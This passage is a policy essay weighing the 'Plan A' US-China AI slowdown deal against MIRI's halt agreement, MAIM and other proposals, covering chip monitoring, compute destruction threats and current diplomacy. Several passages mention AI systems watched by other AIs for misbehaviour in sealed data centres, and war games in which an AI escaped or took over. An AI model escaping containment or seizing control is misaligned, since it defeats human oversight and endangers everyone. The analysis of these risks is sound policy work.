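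Each government would regulate its own labs and could see what the other allowed, but there would be no world regulator. Other countries would join within a year or two, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to data centres that the other side could audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

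A government might still hide some chips and race ahead in secret. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's labs, with far more chips, to do it within months. On that view, the existing race is more dangerous than a deal that some governments break. This is a good argument for trying to slow down, but it doesn't show that governments would keep the deal.

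Publishing research makes cheating easier because a secret project can copy it. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by another of the scenario's co-authors, estimates how much of the labs' progress would reach such a project under three levels of disclosure.

| What the labs disclose | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
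| Nearly all research, but not model weights | 38% | 90% |
| Reports from a closed group of auditors | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing beyond an occasional yes or no from auditors | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. It also assumes that 67% of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, while the benefits of training compute would leak only if someone stole the weights, which is given a 10% chance. Half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%. These are one person's guesses, but they give a rough idea of how much the proposal would give up for public scrutiny. The co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes AI development under the deal, or is on track to, at about 20%.

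### Why 2040?

The delay is a compromise between allowing enough time to make AI safe and limiting the risk that the deal collapses or a secret project catches up. On the risk of collapse, Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. He reports the authors' estimate that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

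In the scenario, the countries let AI improve until the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment in sealed data centres, where AI models from other companies and countries watch them for misbehaviour. The hope is that AI at this level will be clever enough to solve alignment but not to escape. If it hasn't solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

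The countries would have to trust research by AI systems that might be misaligned. Alexander admits this difficulty, and in the scenario the systems are contained at first and trusted gradually. Around 2040 the governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Many governments would find this harder to accept than the slowdown.

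### Destroying each other's data centres

Kokotajlo calls the plan's main safeguard "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips in each country might stop working without regular codes from the other. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its data centres. Staff would presumably destroy the chips before the other side seized them, and both countries would return to roughly the computing capacity they had in 2029.

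This would let some middle powers, such as Canada or Mongolia, demand part-ownership of the data centres, the right to see what happens inside them, or a say in AI policy. They could also threaten to destroy the data centres. Other members, which Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", would get less. They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. But Canada would have to host its closest ally's main rival, under an arrangement that invites the United States to invade if the deal fails. Kokotajlo says the plan doesn't depend on Canada or Mongolia.

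The threat might not be believable, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. If, hypothetically, that meant losing a tenth of everything it values, and doing nothing risked losing everything, it should attack only if it put that risk above 10%. Once AI accounted for half of what it values, the threshold would rise to 50%. The deal would therefore become easier to break as it made both countries richer.

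Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive, so that nobody uses it in a dispute over tariffs. But he accepts that if American companies claimed to have found a safe route to superintelligence, other countries might doubt the claim and still not dare to wreck the world economy. He thinks that outcome would be better than today's race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks.

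If nobody acted, the extra computing capacity would make the new race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares adding this capacity to rebuilding a city out of flammable material. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold in all. Kokotajlo himself says that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

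Tom Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that governments can destroy a data centre but not an algorithm. Spare compute would also let labs use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. Davidson's proposal still looks safer to me on this point, because it doesn't rely on a government being willing to cripple its own economy.

 

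### Who decides what is too dangerous?

The scenario has no formal way to settle disputes. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue by phone until Xi Jinping gives way. The AI Futures Project expects countries to ban whatever a majority considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

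*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that agreements exist largely to replace this kind of bargaining. Two governments that could wreck each other's economies would want to know how a deadlock would be settled before either did so. The essay suggests that the deal lacks a tie-breaking rule because any rule that suited Washington would worry Beijing, and vice versa. It also notes that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. And if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

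Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that openness and mutual threats would be an improvement even without one. That may be true, but governments have to sign the deal before it can improve anything, and they are less likely to sign if they can't tell how disputes would end. A modest procedure might help, such as letting either country pause a disputed method for 60 days while a joint panel studies it, with a limit on how often each country could do so.

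The same essay warns about surveillance. By its account, the plan would let only 100,000 top-end chips' worth of computing serve customers with a firm promise to keep no records, compared with 100 billion chips' worth without that promise, a ratio of one to a million. If people use AI for nearly everything, governments could read nearly all of it. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so this part should probably change. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a different complaint, about tracking where chips are, which a government can do without reading what people ask the AI.

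### The MIRI agreement: stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, wants the two countries to stop instead. MIRI's *Summary* summarizes its draft agreement article by article.

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
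- Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move them to a monitored facility.
- Members restrict research that would make AI much more capable or cheating harder to detect.
- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by unanimous agreement.
- A member must give 12 months' notice before it withdraws.

MIRI's training limit is a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's draft treaty. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as MIRI would allow. People could keep using current models, but labs could not train new ones on that scale. Better algorithms would soon make the limit obsolete, so MIRI would also restrict research on them. One of its precedents is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Plan A would instead make nearly everything public.

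Requiring unanimity avoids one of the problems that sank the Baruch Plan, since neither the United States nor China could be outvoted. But either could also veto a Council ruling that it had cheated. The draft allows a member with credible evidence of cheating to act without a ruling, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with a limited attack on the facility. This might work against a small country, but between the two founders the agreement would depend on their own spies and on fear of retaliation, much as Plan A does.

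Withdrawal has a similar weakness. During the 12-month notice period, the departing country must cooperate while the others make sure it can't go on to build superintelligence. A superpower that had decided to leave would probably refuse to cooperate.

### Why MIRI rejects a joint project

A joint project would stop countries racing each other, but MIRI thinks its researchers would know no more about how to align a superintelligence than those at a private lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. It lists the downsides of stopping, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some added risk of authoritarianism.

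The halt would have to cover every country. MIRI estimates that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only America and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The main reply is that a halt might not last long enough. MIRI thinks one might need to last decades, but Plan A estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, and the chance of lasting 30 years is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the halt failed, the world would be racing again, perhaps with little more knowledge of how to align advanced AI than before. It would also be easier for a secret project to overtake rivals that had stopped development.

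Supporters of a halt can answer that it would allow time to decide how to restart, and that Plan A has no guaranteed exit either, since it depends on AI solving alignment. A halt may also last longer than a slowdown, because there would be no growing AI economy to tempt governments to cheat. Kokotajlo says he might advocate a shutdown instead if he became convinced such deals could last for decades.

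The choice depends mainly on how dangerous expert-level AI is. If people can contain it, ten years of its research could be worth far more than 30 years of human research. If they can't, pausing at that level would be too late. The Plan A co-author who made the leak estimates puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on compute and 20% with no slowdown. The gap between 95% and 50% shows how much the plan depends on governments making good technical decisions.

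### Threats without a treaty

Some proposals, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), rely less on agreement. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on its data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, states would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happened inside the data centres.

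MAIM requires less trust than a treaty, and states already have some of the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. But sabotage only works if a state notices the danger in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. Countries without strong cyber forces or missiles would also have no say in the decision. Plan A involves a similar threat, but countries would agree on the targets beforehand to try to limit bloodshed.

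Another design would put most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would at first make decisions through a streamlined process like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. It could cut off a dangerous project by denying it chips. Member states could stop the organisation with collective off-switches or, in an extreme case, by acting alone. This design would give middle powers more formal influence than Plan A does. But America and China would have to place their most valuable machines under a body they didn't control, which is close to what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union.

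### Would either side want it?

China's best reason to accept Plan A is that it might otherwise lose the AI race. Alexander writes that an "enforced tie" would suit a country that is behind. The United States has less reason to accept, because the more likely it is to win, the less it gains from protecting itself against a loss. Kokotajlo points out that the United States would keep its lead in compute under the deal, though that makes the deal worse for China.

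Chinese leaders may not think they are losing. The critical essay on Plan A puts America's lead at about eight months, but notes that China makes more electricity, batteries, drones and industrial robots than the United States. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. He thinks they probably won't want a deal while they hold both views. If they turned out to be right about catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

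Both governments might also fear dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A president could lose control of the AI or lose power to a company that controlled it, and either country could end up in a nuclear war. These dangers are a better basis for a deal than the two countries' fear of each other, but they would persuade only leaders who expect superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the loudest objection to the plan was that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon. Leaders who share that view won't let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

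Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games about the approach to superintelligence. In several, America and China agreed to shut down most AI, usually after an AI had escaped and often too late. About ten games began with both countries already wanting something like Plan A. These went better on average, but in some a new American administration abandoned the limits and AI took over. In another, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The games are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they can't show what real leaders would do.

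The plan's own authors consider it unlikely. The 80,000 Hours summary gives a 5–20% chance that something like it happens, and Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. If there is also a 50% chance of serious trouble within ten years, the chance of a sound deal that lasts a decade is at most about 10%. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change that the policy needs.

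### Where the talks stand

Official diplomacy has produced much less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this with official talks about other military uses. It also finds that the two governments disagree about the role of the United Nations and the values AI rules should reflect. China has generally favoured broad international bodies, and in July 2025 it proposed a new global organisation for cooperation on AI.

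In April 2025, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that an AI deal with China could define President Trump's legacy. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", an approach Sheehan describes as modest and pragmatic. It would require much less of the two governments than joint control.

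Unofficial contacts go back further. Tsinghua University's CISS, a Chinese security research centre, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two have published three reports on terminology. CISS scholars argue that China and the United States should cooperate on governing AI. They don't speak for the Chinese government, but shared definitions would save time if official negotiators had to write a treaty quickly.

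The two countries are also in dispute over access to the technology. Fudan University describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would align American and allied restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. During the Beijing meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese labs could narrow the gap with American labs to a few months by using loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

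These disputes show how far Washington is from Plan A, under which American labs would publish the methods it is now trying to protect. Kokotajlo points out that export controls also create a practical problem, because if smugglers have brought chips into China that even the government can't locate, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

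The first steps on MIRI's path to an agreement are much smaller, and would not require either country to slow its AI development. The two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking their own chips, and later set up secure channels between senior officials.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with America regulating its own labs, for instance by requiring them to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50%. Such regulation would also make an offer to China more convincing, because America would already be slowing its own progress. He expects China to catch up only a little, since its labs get many of their advances by copying, spying on or distilling American models.
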